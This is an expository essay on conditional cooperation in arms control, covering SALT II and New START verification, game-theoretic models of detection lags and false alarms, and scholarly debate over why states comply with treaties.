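# Conditional cooperation tied to verifiable conduct in arms control and technology agreements

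## What a conditional agreement consists of

A conditional commitment is a promise to act, or to hold back, that applies only while the other party meets a stated condition. States have used such promises mostly in arms control, which Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin defined in 1961 as military cooperation between potential enemies to make war less likely, less destructive or less expensive to prepare for. This definition covers demilitarised zones and bans on chemical weapons as well as the missile treaties of the Cold War. Governments have also written such conditions into trade agreements, and researchers have more recently proposed them for artificial intelligence, where the condition might be measured in chips or calculations.

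SALT II, the second agreement from the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, is one of the plainest examples of a conditional agreement. The United States and the Soviet Union signed it in 1979. It capped each side at 2,400 long-range missile launchers and heavy bombers, with a cut to 2,250 due by the end of 1981. The United States never ratified it, because of the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, so the treaty never took legal effect. *Negotiating Nuclear Verification* (Mayhew, Bernstein and colleagues, 2026) recounts that each government still agreed to keep to the terms for as long as the other did. The arrangement broke down in the mid-1980s as relations worsened.

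Rivals rarely make formal agreements about their weapons. In *Enemies in Agreement*, the political scientist Jane Vaynman (2026) counts about 225 since 1713, which is fewer than one a year and only somewhat more than the number of wars between states. Her count includes terms that victors imposed on the defeated, such as the Treaty of Versailles, where the restraint was mostly one-sided. It excludes tacit understandings, which nobody has tallied. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, also describes arms control as "the exception rather than the rule" (CNAS 2022). The number of agreements in force has recently shrunk, too. By April 2026 New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear forces, had expired with nothing to replace it.

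### The four parts

Any conditional commitment has four parts, even if the parties never wrote all of them down. The first is an obligation, which is what a party must do or refrain from doing. The second is an indicator, an observable fact such as a count, a reading or an event that shows others whether the party is keeping the obligation. An indicator often has a threshold, the value at which an obligation or a response begins, such as the 2,400 limit in SALT II. The third is a compliance finding, a judgement that the party has or has not kept its terms. The fourth is the consequence of that judgement, which can be a penalty or a benefit. Under SALT II, the reward for compliance was the other side's continued compliance.

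Some treaties lack some of these parts. *Coming to Terms with Security* (2003), a handbook published by the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) and the London research centre VERTIC, includes a survey of treaty provisions. It lists no procedure for disputes and no means of enforcement for either the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which bans the use of chemical and bacteriological weapons, or the 1963 treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. Under the 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, by contrast, the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civilian nuclear plants, can ask a state to correct a violation, cut off technical help, demand the return of materials and equipment, and report the state to the UN Security Council.

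If an agreement doesn't specify the consequences of a violation, other governments can still protest, recall diplomats, suspend aid or impose sanctions. But a state considering whether to cheat has to guess how severe the response would be and may underestimate it.

### Monitoring and verification

Monitoring is collecting information about what a party does. Verification, a term often used interchangeably with monitoring, is using that information and any other evidence to judge whether the party is complying. For example, recording a tremor with a seismometer is monitoring, and analyzing the recording to decide whether the tremor was an earthquake or a bomb is verification. The compliance finding is a further step, in which a government must decide whether to adopt the analysts' view and answer publicly for its decision.

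Much of the monitoring in nuclear arms control has come from national technical means, which are a state's own satellites, seismometers and other remote sensors, used without the other side's help. SALT II relied on them alone. UNIDIR calls the term a euphemism for every source of information a state has, including intelligence agencies, and notes that negotiators have tended to avoid defining it. Some treaties permit national technical means only "in accordance with international law", wording meant to exclude espionage. Several American treaties with Moscow also forbid either side from interfering with the other's sensors.

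An on-site inspection is a visit by foreign or international inspectors to a place where they can check the indicator. Visits are short, and the treaty usually sets how much notice the inspectors give, how long they may stay and what they may see. Unlike a routine inspection, which implies no suspicion, a challenge inspection follows evidence that something is wrong. Under many multilateral treaties, the accused state has no right to refuse a challenge inspection that the treaty's governing body has approved.

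A confidence-building measure is a step, such as a hotline or advance notice of a military exercise, that reduces uncertainty without limiting anyone's forces. A state may take it voluntarily, or a treaty may require it. Such a measure can make a conditional commitment to restraint easier to reach or keep, but it is not itself a commitment to restraint, since a state that announces its exercises has not promised to hold fewer of them.

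### An invented agreement

Suppose two rivals, Arden and Brenn, each own 500 mobile missile launchers. They agree to scrap 50 a year for four years and then stay at 300. Each may stop cutting if the other falls behind. The obligation is the yearly cut, and the indicator is the number of launchers. Every launcher carries a uniquely numbered tag that nobody can copy or move without leaving a trace. UNIDIR explains that because any untagged launcher is automatically a violation, inspectors can check tags at randomly selected places instead of counting the whole force.

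In the first year both sides comply. Each begins with a baseline declaration that lists its 500 launchers and their locations, and inspectors visit some bases to check the list. Brenn then cuts up 50 launchers in the open, where Arden's satellites can photograph the wreckage, and its next declaration lists 450. Arden's inspectors read the tags at a handful of bases, and everything matches. Arden now has several sources of information that agree, and a cheat would have had to get past all of them. Brenn could still have a hidden launcher, which no affordable amount of inspection could rule out. Arden's government finds Brenn in compliance, so Arden scraps its own next 50 launchers.

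In the third year, when each side should be down to 350 launchers, a satellite photograph shows twelve vehicles that look like launchers outside a depot that Brenn did not declare. This suggests a violation, but Arden has at least four possible explanations. Brenn may be hiding launchers. The vehicles may be cranes built on the same chassis. They may be old launchers going to the scrapyard a few weeks late and missing from the paperwork. Or Brenn may have removed the arms that raise the missiles and concluded, from a badly drafted clause, that the vehicles no longer counted as launchers. Arden can't tell from the photograph which explanation is right. A sensible procedure has to distinguish them, because a secret force warrants a much stronger response than the letter Arden should send about a late delivery to a scrapyard.

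If the two states have followed American and Russian practice, no outside body will settle the matter. *Monitoring, Verification, & Compliance Resolution in US-Russian Arms Control* (Podvig and Woolf, 2019) describes how treaties between those countries set up joint commissions where the parties could ask questions and work out fixes, while each government judged the evidence for itself. So Arden raises the depot in the commission and asks for a visit. If its inspectors find cranes, the alarm was false and the agreement continues, but if they find twelve untagged launchers, Brenn has broken the terms.

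Arden has to judge separately how much the violation matters. Twelve launchers are about 3 percent of the permitted force. According to *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control*, the usual American test for a treaty is whether the United States could detect a militarily significant violation in time to respond and offset the threat. Twelve launchers might well not be significant by that test, and Arden would have caught them early. Its leaders may still worry about what else the other government is prepared to hide.

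Arden then has to choose a consequence. It could hold its own force at 350 until Brenn destroys the extra twelve, which would be proportionate and easy to reverse. It could leave the agreement altogether. It could also do nothing, because accusing Brenn might reveal how good Arden's satellites are, because ministers might disagree about whether Brenn acted on purpose, or because Arden might want Brenn's help with something else. Brenn has to interpret whatever Arden does. If the vehicles really were cranes and Arden stopped its cuts without waiting for a visit, Brenn would think Arden had broken the deal.

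### What a state has and what it does

The launcher agreement limits what each state has, as did SALT II and the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, which at first allowed each superpower two missile-defence sites with up to 100 interceptors at each. Other agreements limit what a state does, such as testing warheads, sending troops into a border zone or using a certain weapon in war. The Chemical Weapons Convention does both by banning the stockpiling and use of chemical weapons.

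The difference matters most for the indicator. A stockpile persists, so a monitor who misses it in March may find it in June. An act ends, so the monitor has to detect it under way or find evidence it left behind. Acts are not always harder to monitor, however, since a nuclear explosion shakes the ground or scatters radioactive debris, while a launcher can be hidden in a shed.

States' ability to observe compliance also shapes what they are willing to promise. Washington and Moscow first discussed a ban on all nuclear tests but, as Mayhew and colleagues relate, could not agree on the number of on-site inspections. In 1963 they settled for banning tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, which each could monitor from a distance with national technical means. Underground testing, for which they had wanted inspectors, stayed legal.

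### Unconditional restraint and linkage

States also restrain themselves without asking for anything in return. *Forms of arms control*, a unit of an online course on non-proliferation, describes unilateral measures as steps that a state takes without consulting its opponent, often as a goodwill gesture and with at least an implied hope that the opponent will follow. That hope can make unconditional restraint hard to distinguish from conditional restraint. Mixed motives add to the difficulty, since a government may present giving up a weapon as restraint when it could not have afforded the weapon anyway. A practical test is to treat restraint as unconditional if it continues even when the other side does nothing.

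Verification is also possible without a bargain. *Verification Without a Treaty* (Patton and Podvig, 2025) proposes demonstrative verification, in which a state sets out to prove its own compliance to an international audience. The state would publish a detailed protocol, rely on open data rather than intelligence estimates, and perhaps invite independent observers. It could do this even for a promise made to no specific party. The evidence would be just as useful to a rival deciding whether to reciprocate, so such a demonstration might come before a conditional agreement as well as take the place of one.

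A state practices linkage when it makes cooperation on one issue conditional on the other side's conduct on an unrelated issue. In February 1969 Henry Kissinger, the US national security adviser, sent President Nixon talking points drafted by the National Security Council staff on whether to open arms talks with Moscow. The draft in Kissinger's *Memorandum From the President’s Assistant for National Security Affairs* disclaimed any preconditions but added that the two sides could not hold mutually beneficial arms talks "while major crises fester", with the Middle East and Vietnam especially in mind.

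Nothing the Soviet Union did with its missiles could have met that condition, and the draft gave no measure of how much calmer Vietnam had to become. Such vagueness is typical of linkage, and part of its appeal is that the government applying it can declare itself satisfied whenever it likes. The talks opened later in 1969 and produced two agreements by May 1972, while American forces were still fighting in Vietnam. A conditional commitment in the narrower sense ties restraint to conduct on the same subject, and both sides can check whether the condition holds. Both arrangements applied to SALT II. Linkage blocked ratification because Soviet troops were in Afghanistan, but each side kept to the limits for as long as it saw the other doing so.

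A conditional commitment can fail if its indicator is conduct that nobody can measure well, because violations then go undetected or innocent behaviour triggers a response. It can also fail if the promised benefits or penalties do not follow. UNIDIR warns that compliance procedures do not guarantee that the other parties will act, even on credible evidence of a violation.

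## Why mutual restraint can hold, and how monitoring errors undo it

No court can compel two rival states to keep a conditional agreement. The political scientist Xinyuan Dai observes that since the mid-1980s one simple model, the repeated prisoner's dilemma, has largely shaped the study of how international institutions cope with this problem. It explains why two selfish governments might keep such an agreement and gives a rough idea of how quickly and reliably each would have to detect the other's violations.

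### The repeated prisoner's dilemma

Each year, Arden and Brenn, the two states that agreed to scrap launchers, each either comply or violate. If both comply, each gets a payoff of 3 (R, the reward). If both violate, they have an arms race and each gets 1 (P, the punishment). If only one violates, it gets 5 (T, the temptation) and the other gets 0 (S, the sucker's payoff).

In any single year, Arden does better by violating, whatever Brenn does. It gets 5 instead of 3 if Brenn complies, and 1 instead of 0 if Brenn violates. Brenn faces the same choice. So both violate and get 1 each, although each would have gotten 3 if both had complied.

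Repetition changes this because Brenn can respond next year to what Arden does now. How much that matters to Arden depends on its discount factor, δ, a number between 0 and 1 that gives the present value of a payoff of 1 due next year. A government that discounts the future at 5 percent a year has a δ of about 0.95. If it also sees a 25 percent chance each year that the agreement will end for some unrelated reason, its δ falls to about 0.71.

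The harshest possible response is permanent retaliation, which means complying until the other side violates once and then violating for ever. Suppose Arden has adopted this rule. If Brenn complies, it gets 3 every year, which is worth R/(1 − δ) today. If it violates, it gets 5 this year and 1 in every later year, worth T + δP/(1 − δ). Compliance is at least as good when

δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P) = (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5.

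Restraint can hold if each government cares about next year at least half as much as about this year. Robert Axelrod (2000), in *On Six Advances in Cooperation Theory*, notes that if permanent retaliation cannot sustain cooperation, no other conditional strategy can. A weight of 0.5 on next year is therefore the minimum for any conditional strategy.

Milder strategies work only if the parties are more patient. Tit for tat complies in the first year and then copies the other side's move from the year before. Because it punishes each violation with only one of its own, a rival might try violating every other year. That is also unprofitable only if δ exceeds (T − R)/(R − S), which is about 0.67 here.

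### Slow and uncertain detection

So far Arden has learned of a violation by the end of the year in which it began. Suppose there is a detection lag of L years instead. Brenn then collects 5 for L years before its payoff drops to 1, and compliance pays only when

δ^L ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

With a lag of four years, δ must be at least 0.84, the fourth root of 0.5. The penalty is four years away, so Brenn complies only if it cares about a year that distant at least half as much as the present. A government with a δ of 0.95 would still comply with a lag of thirteen years, while one with a δ of 0.71 would cheat with a lag of three.

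Detection is also a matter of chance, which depends on such things as how many sites inspectors can visit. Suppose Brenn's violation continues from year to year, and Arden has a probability d of discovering it in each. Every year of cheating gains Brenn T − R, but carries a chance d of losing R − P in every year that follows. Compliance pays when

δd(R − P) ≥ (1 − δ)(T − R).

With certain detection, the formula again gives a minimum δ of 0.5. The minimum rises to 0.83 if d is 0.2 and to 0.95 if d is 0.05. With a one-in-five chance each year, Arden takes five years on average to find the violation. This deters Brenn slightly better than certain discovery after exactly five years, which would require a δ of at least 0.87, because Brenn can't count on the first few years being safe.

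Rival governments can do little to make each other more patient, but they can improve monitoring so that they detect violations sooner or more reliably. Better monitoring may allow them to keep an agreement that they would otherwise be too short-sighted to keep.

### False alarms

Missed violations tempt states to cheat, while false alarms can wreck an agreement that both sides are keeping. The strategy tit for tat shows how this can happen. Around 1980 Axelrod invited academics, and later computer hobbyists too, to submit programs that would play the repeated prisoner's dilemma against one another, and tit for tat won both tournaments. *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament* (Knight, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) reports that tit for tat won about 63 percent of 25,000 runs of the second tournament, using the restored surviving code and the payoffs above.

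Tit for tat competed in a field where programs cooperated 75 percent of the time and always knew what their opponent had done. When Knight and colleagues reversed 1 percent of moves at random, cooperation fell to 65 percent and tit for tat dropped out of the top ten. They add that the comparison is a little unfair, since many entrants would have written more forgiving programs if they had expected errors.

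Suppose Arden and Brenn both play tit for tat, and in year four Arden mistakes some of Brenn's cranes for launchers. Arden violates in reply in year five. Brenn, which has complied throughout, sees an unprovoked violation and retaliates in year six, while Arden returns to compliance because Brenn complied in year five. Arden then retaliates in year seven, and the two keep taking turns violating, with an average payoff of 2.5 instead of 3. A second error might end this cycle or make it worse. The documentation for the *Include noise* option in Axelrod-Python, an open-source library for these games, gives a sequence in which two reversed moves take a pair of tit-for-tat players from steady cooperation to steady defection.

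In the long run, the two states spend a quarter of their time in each of the four possible combinations. Their average payoff is 2.25, the same as if each had decided by coin toss every year. Making errors rarer doesn't raise this average, because it lengthens the feuds as well as the peaceful spells. Molander (1985), in *The Optimal Level of Generosity in a Selfish, Uncertain Environment*, found that the performance of tit for tat deteriorates drastically even when noise is arbitrarily low.

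Permanent retaliation is even more fragile, because a single false alarm ends the agreement permanently. Even without noise, it did badly in Axelrod's second tournament, finishing 52nd of 62 entries and last among the 39 that never defected first. Many opposing programs defected occasionally to test what would go unpunished, and the program, unlike a treaty partner, could not announce in advance how it would respond.

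### Generosity and contrition

One remedy is generous tit for tat, which lets some violations pass. The difficulty is choosing how many. If Arden forgives with probability g, Brenn can try an occasional violation, gaining T − R and then losing R − S with probability 1 − g. Brenn could also violate every year and live off Arden's forgiveness. For a very patient rival, neither plan pays as long as g is no higher than the smaller of

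1 − (T − R)/(R − S) and (R − P)/(T − P).

With these payoffs, the two limits are one third and one half, so Arden can safely forgive a third of the violations it sees. A single false alarm then leads to an average of two acts of retaliation, counting both sides, instead of an endless series. According to Grim (1996), Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund found in 1992 that generous tit for tat with this forgiveness rate eventually displaced its competitors in a population whose members made random errors.

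The safe amount of generosity shrinks if the rival is less patient, and is about a quarter at a δ of 0.9. It also shrinks if Arden often misses violations. If the probability of detection is below about two thirds, even ordinary tit for tat fails to deter Brenn, because one year of retaliation is too small a penalty for a violation that often goes undetected.

Contrition is another remedy. A contrite player that violates by mistake accepts the other side's retaliation without hitting back, which ends the exchange. A 1995 computer tournament tested both remedies with random errors in the players' moves, and was supplemented by an ecological simulation in which strategies that scored well became more common in the next generation. Generosity was highly effective against players that had not adapted to noise. Against players that had adapted, contrition restored cooperation faster and carried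 no risk of exploitation. A third strategy, Pavlov, which switches its move whenever the last payoff was low, was not robust.

Contrition works only if the party at fault knows it is at fault. Brenn can be contrite about launchers that reached the scrapyard late, but not about cranes that Arden mistook for a violation, and Arden won't be contrite while it believes that Brenn cheated. For the false alarms that matter most in arms control, the two governments must find out who was wrong before contrition can work. Generosity doesn't require them to know this, and the psychologist Charles Osgood's Cold War proposal for graduated reciprocal steps relied on something similar to generosity.

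### Punishment when nobody has cheated

If detection is poor, a penalty must last longer than one year to deter violations, and if false alarms are common, it must also end. Green and Porter (1984) studied the same problem in cartels in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*. In their model, firms agree to hold down output to keep prices high. Each firm can see the market price, but not how much the others produce. A low price may mean that a rival is secretly selling more, or only that demand is weak. When the price falls below a set trigger, the firms start a price war that lasts a fixed time, then return to restraint.

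In equilibrium no firm cheats, so every price war follows a fall in demand. The firms know this but still start price wars when prices drop, because cheating would go unpunished if they excused low prices.

The same logic applies to Arden and Brenn. Suppose an alarm that both can see goes off with probability d in a year when one of them violates, and with probability f in a year when both comply. After an alarm both abandon restraint for K years and then resume it. With the payoffs above, restraint holds when

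δ(1 − δ^K)(d − 2f) ≥ 1 − δ.

False alarms weaken the agreement in two ways. They narrow the difference between the consequences of cheating and complying, and they reduce the agreement's value, so a party that cheats has less to lose. The table gives the shortest punishment that still deters cheating when δ is 0.95 and the detection probability is 0.5.

| False alarms per year of compliance | Shortest punishment that deters | Share of years spent in punishment | Average payoff |
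|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3 years | 0% | 3.00 |
| 5% | 3 years | 13% | 2.74 |
| 10% | 4 years | 29% | 2.43 |
| 15% | 6 years | 47% | 2.05 |
| 20% | 15 years | 75% | 1.50 |
| 25% | none works | – | – |

At a 15 percent false-alarm rate, two states that never cheat spend 47 percent of their time punishing each other. But governments, unlike the firms in the model, can ask for an explanation or a visit before they respond. If inspections screened out two thirds of the false alarms without letting real violations through, the time spent on punishment would fall to 13 percent.

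It is less clear that real people go back to cooperating on schedule. *The Role of Information and Monitoring on Collusion* reports a laboratory experiment that tested this theory among others. Monitoring was a key factor in collusion, as the theory predicts, but permanent price wars described the participants' behaviour better than temporary ones. Governments that want a suspension to be temporary would therefore be wise to agree in advance on how it ends.

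### The dispute over why states comply

In all of these calculations, an apparent violation is either deliberate cheating or an error by the monitor. The lawyers Chayes and Chayes (1993) argue in *On Compliance* that states seldom violate a treaty deliberately, and they give three reasons that more often explain a breach.

A state may appear to violate a treaty because the terms are ambiguous. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty required new early-warning radars to stand on the "periphery" of a country's territory. The Soviet Union built some as far as 400 kilometres from the border, and it was debatable whether that counted as the periphery. A state may also lack the capacity to comply. Four years after the signing of the Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting chemicals, only about half its members had fully reported their consumption, and most of the others were developing countries that could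 not collect the data without technical help. Finally, large economic and social changes take time, so compliance measured at a single moment can mislead.

If this is right, the remedies for non-compliance are clearer rules, technical and financial help, and more openness about each party's conduct. Chayes and Chayes consider sanctions costly, hard to organise and of doubtful use. They also think a treaty can survive considerable non-compliance, much as a highway authority can tolerate drivers who go ten miles an hour over the limit. In the 1980s, American presidents sent Congress long lists of alleged Soviet violations without any serious move to leave the treaties concerned.

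Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, accept that compliance is generally high but think we can infer little from this about whether states need enforcement. They compare treaties to school orchestras that rehearse less than they used to but still make few mistakes, perhaps because they have switched to easier music. States also choose which treaties to sign, and may choose ones they have little reason to break. The important variable is what they call the depth of cooperation, which is how far a treaty makes states depart from what they would have done without it.

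In a model of two states that would each charge a 100 percent tariff without an agreement, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of the treaty as the agreed cut gets deeper. A 5 percent cut needs a threatened punishment of only two periods, but even permanent punishment can't support a cut of more than about 37 percent.

SALT II fits their argument well. It reduced the number of launchers and bombers but allowed a 40 percent increase in land-based missiles carrying several warheads. Together with the cruise missiles it permitted on bombers, this allowed total weapons to grow by 50 to 70 percent. The START treaty of 1991 fits less well, since it cut strategic delivery vehicles by about 30 percent and warheads by 40 percent with no provision for enforcement. Downs and colleagues reply that START may not be as deep as it looks, because the Soviet government whose plans would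 serve as the baseline was disappearing. That may be true, but it makes their theory hard to refute, because anyone could explain away a deep agreement without enforcement by saying that the parties no longer wanted the weapons.

Chayes and Chayes doubt that compliance statistics could settle the question. They ask how a researcher should count Iraq's unbroken respect for the borders of Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia against its invasions of Iran and Kuwait. More useful evidence would come from tracking how enforcement changes as one set of rules becomes stricter. If enforcement matters, we would expect states to strengthen it as they deepen their commitments. Trade is the best example. Under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, either party to a dispute could veto retaliation, and members used sanctions only once. When governments agreed on much more demanding rules and set up the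 World Trade Organization, they also made approval of retaliation automatic unless every member objected.

Individual breaches can also help distinguish deliberate cheating from a lack of money or an unclear rule. If a state stops violating once it receives money or a clearer rule, it probably wasn't trying to cheat. Concealment suggests that it was. Under the Washington Naval Treaty of the 1920s, for example, Japan built a cruiser 20 percent heavier than it had announced, and misreporting the ship's weight is hard to explain as confusion about the limit.

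Some evidence supports both sides. From 1954 to 1978 governments tried to limit the oil that tankers discharged at sea, but discharges ran at three to thirty times the legal limit. Governments then required tankers to carry separate ballast tanks, and compliance became almost perfect. Inspectors could now check a ship in port, as advocates of openness would recommend. Ports could also detain a ship that lacked the right certificate, which cost the operator about $20,000 a day. Because both changes came together, the case can't show which mattered more.

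The Soviet radar at Krasnoyarsk in Siberia is similarly mixed evidence. It was 700 kilometres from the nearest border, and even Chayes and Chayes say that it was widely regarded as a deliberate breach. Washington stayed in the treaty and argued about the radar for years, but it also tied progress on new agreements to a solution, and Moscow eventually admitted the breach and agreed to remove the radar. Ambiguity and lack of capacity may well explain most breaches of most treaties, but the argument for enforcement is stronger when military rivals agree to give up something they badly want.

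### Where the model misleads

The model has one decision-maker on each side, while real governments contain ministries, armed services and legislatures that want different things. A weapons laboratory might break a limit that the foreign ministry intended to keep, and a threat aimed at the ministry might not deter the laboratory. As Downs and colleagues point out, politicians also sometimes gain from breaching a trade agreement to protect an industry. Leaders may therefore prefer weaker penalties that prevent constant violations but allow an occasional one.

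The payoffs are also invented, and nobody can measure the true ones, even though payoffs strongly affect behaviour. *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?* describes experiments by Anatol Rapoport and Albert Chammah with seven versions of the game, in which cooperation ranged from about 27 to 77 percent. Payoffs also change during the life of a treaty. If a cheaper weapon made an arms race less painful, so that P rose from 1 to 2, the discount factor needed for cooperation under permanent retaliation would rise from 0.5 to 0.67. States that had kept an agreement for years might then abandon it even if monitoring had not worsened. Changes can also favour cooperation. Downs and colleagues concede that changes in technology, prices, ideas and domestic politics have done more for cooperation than enforcement and dispute resolution combined.

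The most dangerous assumption for arms control is that the game always continues. If a hidden programme gave Brenn such a lead that Arden could never retaliate, Brenn would receive 5 for ever, and patience would make cheating more attractive instead of less. With these payoffs, even a perfectly patient government would cheat if it thought it was more likely than not to gain a decisive lead before being discovered. Arden's threats would not help, because it could not carry them out once Brenn had the lead. Arden would need an indicator that reveals the programme while there is still time to respond.

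## Choosing an indicator of conduct

A usable indicator has six properties. It must give early warning, the other side's monitors must be able to observe it, and it must separate permitted activity from forbidden activity. In 1963, seismologists could not always tell an underground nuclear test from an earthquake (Daley, 2026, *Proving the Negative*). Monitors must also be able to attribute what they see to a particular state, which is easy for a missile silo and much harder for a computer intrusion that passes through three countries. The indicator must be hard to fake, or a state could easily look compliant while it cheats. Finally, it must track what the other side fears.

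Few indicators have all six properties, and negotiators often have to trade one off against another. A government that fears a missile attack would most like to count warheads, but warheads can be out of sight in a storeroom or under a missile's nose cone. Satellites can count silos, which are large and can't move, but photographs don't show how many warheads each missile carries. Negotiators therefore often settle for a proxy, something easier to observe that usually rises and falls with what they care about.

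### Missile silos and biotechnology

How good a proxy can be depends largely on the technology. The political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe classify dual-use technologies, which have both civilian and military uses, along two dimensions. Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell the two uses apart. It depends on what the equipment looks like, how a state makes and deploys it, and how fast the state could convert civilian equipment into weapons. Integration is how widely the armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. Monitors need to see more when distinguishability is low. That access is more damaging to the inspected state when integration is high, because an inspector checking one weapon also learns about other forces and industries.

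Daley retells a contrast between missile silos and biotechnology. Silos are large, stay in one place and look like little else, and long-range missiles have few uses. But a fermenter may produce beer, vaccines or biological weapons, and the building around it may hold trade secrets unrelated to weapons. An inspector would have to look closely to learn anything, which could expose those secrets and seriously harm the owner.

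Other technologies fall between these extremes. Nuclear fuel plants are hard to distinguish from bomb programmes, but they are isolated from the rest of the economy, so states have accepted intrusive inspections of them. Shipyards are full of secrets, but battleships are easy to tell from freighters, and the naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 relied on each state's own intelligence. An observer who could recognise a cruiser couldn't necessarily tell how much it weighed, however, and Japan took advantage of this.

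Military and civilian uses of a technology can also become easier to tell apart. In 1964 the United States proposed a freeze on ballistic missiles, but the Soviet Union was using the same boosters and launch sites for its missiles and its space programme. The United States wanted to inspect both, the Soviet Union refused, and the talks failed. By the early 1970s space rockets had grown larger and still flew from a few well-known sites, while the military had moved its missiles into hardened silos. American negotiators stopped asking for inspections. Satellites had also improved by then, so it is hard to say how much each change mattered, but Vaynman and Volpe point to a 1971 intelligence estimate in which analysts attributed their confidence to the differences between space rockets and missiles.

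They classified 24 technologies. Five fell into what they call the dead zone, where a technology is both hard to distinguish and highly integrated: cyber weapons, drones, motor vehicles, modern biotechnology and, since about 1970, space technology. Only biotechnology led to an arms control agreement, the Biological Weapons Convention, which has serious verification problems. This supports their theory, but five cases are not many. States have had little reason to limit motor vehicles anyway, and when the researchers judged how distinguishable each technology was, they knew which talks had failed.

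### Counting under New START

Long-range missiles are among the easiest weapons to distinguish, yet the United States and Russia needed pages of rules to agree on how to count them. New START, which came into force in February 2011, limited each side to 700 deployed missiles and heavy bombers and 1,550 deployed warheads, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2022). A further limit of 800 covered all launchers and heavy bombers, deployed or not, which restricted how fast a state could bring stored missiles into use.

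Two earlier treaties had counted warheads differently. Under the 1991 START treaty, the parties counted launchers and multiplied by a fixed number of warheads for each type of missile, usually the largest number ever tested on it. This method was easy to check from a distance, but the count could be badly wrong. For example, the United States had 100 empty silos that counted as if they still held armed missiles. The Moscow Treaty of 2002 had no counting rules. The United States included bombs and cruise missiles stored near its bombers and Russia left such weapons out, so the two governments reported different sets of weapons under the same limit.

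New START counted the actual number of re-entry vehicles, the cones that protect warheads on their way down, on each deployed missile, but it counted each bomber as one warhead, whatever it could carry. Neither the United States nor Russia keeps nuclear weapons loaded on its bombers from day to day, so inspectors would have found none, and the negotiators needed an arbitrary number. Some American bombers could carry up to 20 cruise missiles, so fifty of them would count as 50 warheads but could carry as many as 1,000. The encyclopaedia entry *New START* estimates that the true total could exceed the limit by a few hundred.

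The two sides kept a shared database listing the location of every missile, launcher and bomber under the treaty, with a unique identifier for each, usually the factory serial number. They updated the data every six months, notified each other when they moved a weapon between sites, and gave 48 hours' notice before a solid-fuel missile left the factory. As with Brenn's tagged launchers, a missile in the wrong place was itself a violation.

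Each side could make 18 short-notice inspections a year, 10 at operational bases and 8 at places such as storage and repair sites. At a missile base, the hosts first told the inspectors how many warheads each missile carried, and the inspectors then chose one missile to check. The hosts could cover the re-entry vehicles to hide their design, but the inspectors had to be able to count them. Since the hosts did not know which missile the inspectors would choose, an extra warhead on any missile at the base could have been discovered.

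Each side used all 18 of its inspections in 2011, according to the *New START Treaty Implementation Update*. The Federation of American Scientists' *First New START Data After Extension Shows Compliance* reports that by early 2021 the two sides had carried out a combined 328 inspections and exchanged 21,727 notifications, or about six a day. The table combines data from the first exchange, published in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *START Counting*, with later figures from the Arms Control Association's *Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces Under New START*.

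| | Limit | United States, February 2011 | Russia, February 2011 | Russia, March 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deployed warheads | 1,550 | 1,800 | 1,537 | 1,474 |
| Deployed missiles and bombers | 700 | 882 | 521 | 526 |
| All launchers and bombers | 800 | 1,124 | 865 | 761 |

Russia was already below two of the three limits on the day the treaty began. Its compliance with those two is therefore weak evidence that the treaty changed its behaviour, an objection Downs and colleagues raise about shallow agreements. The limits still gave Washington a way to notice if Russia started to build up.

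Verifying New START's warhead limit depended on inspections. Russia refused them from 2022, and by January 2023 the United States could no longer precisely verify the number of deployed Russian warheads, although officials thought it was probably still under the limit, Air & Space Forces Magazine reported. Satellites could still locate silos and submarines, but they could not show how many warheads each missile carried. Russia later suspended the treaty and stopped sending data and notifications, while promising to respect the limits, according to the State Department's *2024 New START Treaty Implementation Report* (2025).

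### What the count left out

New START limited where a state could store missiles, but not how many it could store. It did not cover China, which was not a party, or shorter-range nuclear weapons, which Russia was building more of. It also did not count several new Russian weapons, including a nuclear-powered torpedo. The Federation of American Scientists thought these new weapons were too few to upset the balance in the foreseeable future.

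Critics also argued that the treaty might not cover missile launchers on trains, because it defined a mobile launcher as one on a "self-propelled" device and a railway wagon has no engine. Defenders replied that a broader definition elsewhere in the text covered any device for launching a long-range missile, and that the treaty's joint commission could settle how to inspect a new type. Neither country had missiles on trains at the time, so nobody had to test the argument.

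Most of these omissions were defensible in 2010. The Soviet Union had produced dozens of missiles a year in the 1980s, but Russia was adding fewer than ten. The Congressional Research Service notes that Russia would struggle to fill its permitted 700, let alone hide a reserve. Negotiators accepted simpler and cheaper monitoring because they were less worried about evasion. That judgement depended on Russia's missile production and its relations with Washington, either of which could change while the treaty was in force.

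### Ships, troops and satellites

Some agreements use indicators of behaviour instead of counting weapons. The United States and the Soviet Union signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement in 1972, after several collisions and dangerous flights near each other's ships. According to a summary by the Federation of American Scientists, its rules include keeping surveillance ships at a safe distance, using agreed signals and not simulating attacks. The Soviet Union had wanted fixed minimum distances, but the US Navy insisted on general rules of conduct.

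Two years after the agreement took effect, incidents had fallen from 100 a year to 40, according to Pedrozo (2012). The agreement may not explain the whole decline, because American involvement in Vietnam, which had brought the two fleets closer together, was ending in the same years.

The evidence is better for the annual review, at which officers from the two navies discussed complaints. In April 1980, a few months after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, the United States accused Soviet ships and aircraft of repeatedly breaking the rules around the USS *Harlan County*, a landing ship observing exercises in the Barents Sea. The head of the US Navy considered postponing the review. A Pentagon legal adviser objected that the Soviets might call a postponement a breach, and that the review was the proper place to seek redress. The Americans went to Moscow for the review but declined the usual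 lavish entertainment outside the capital.

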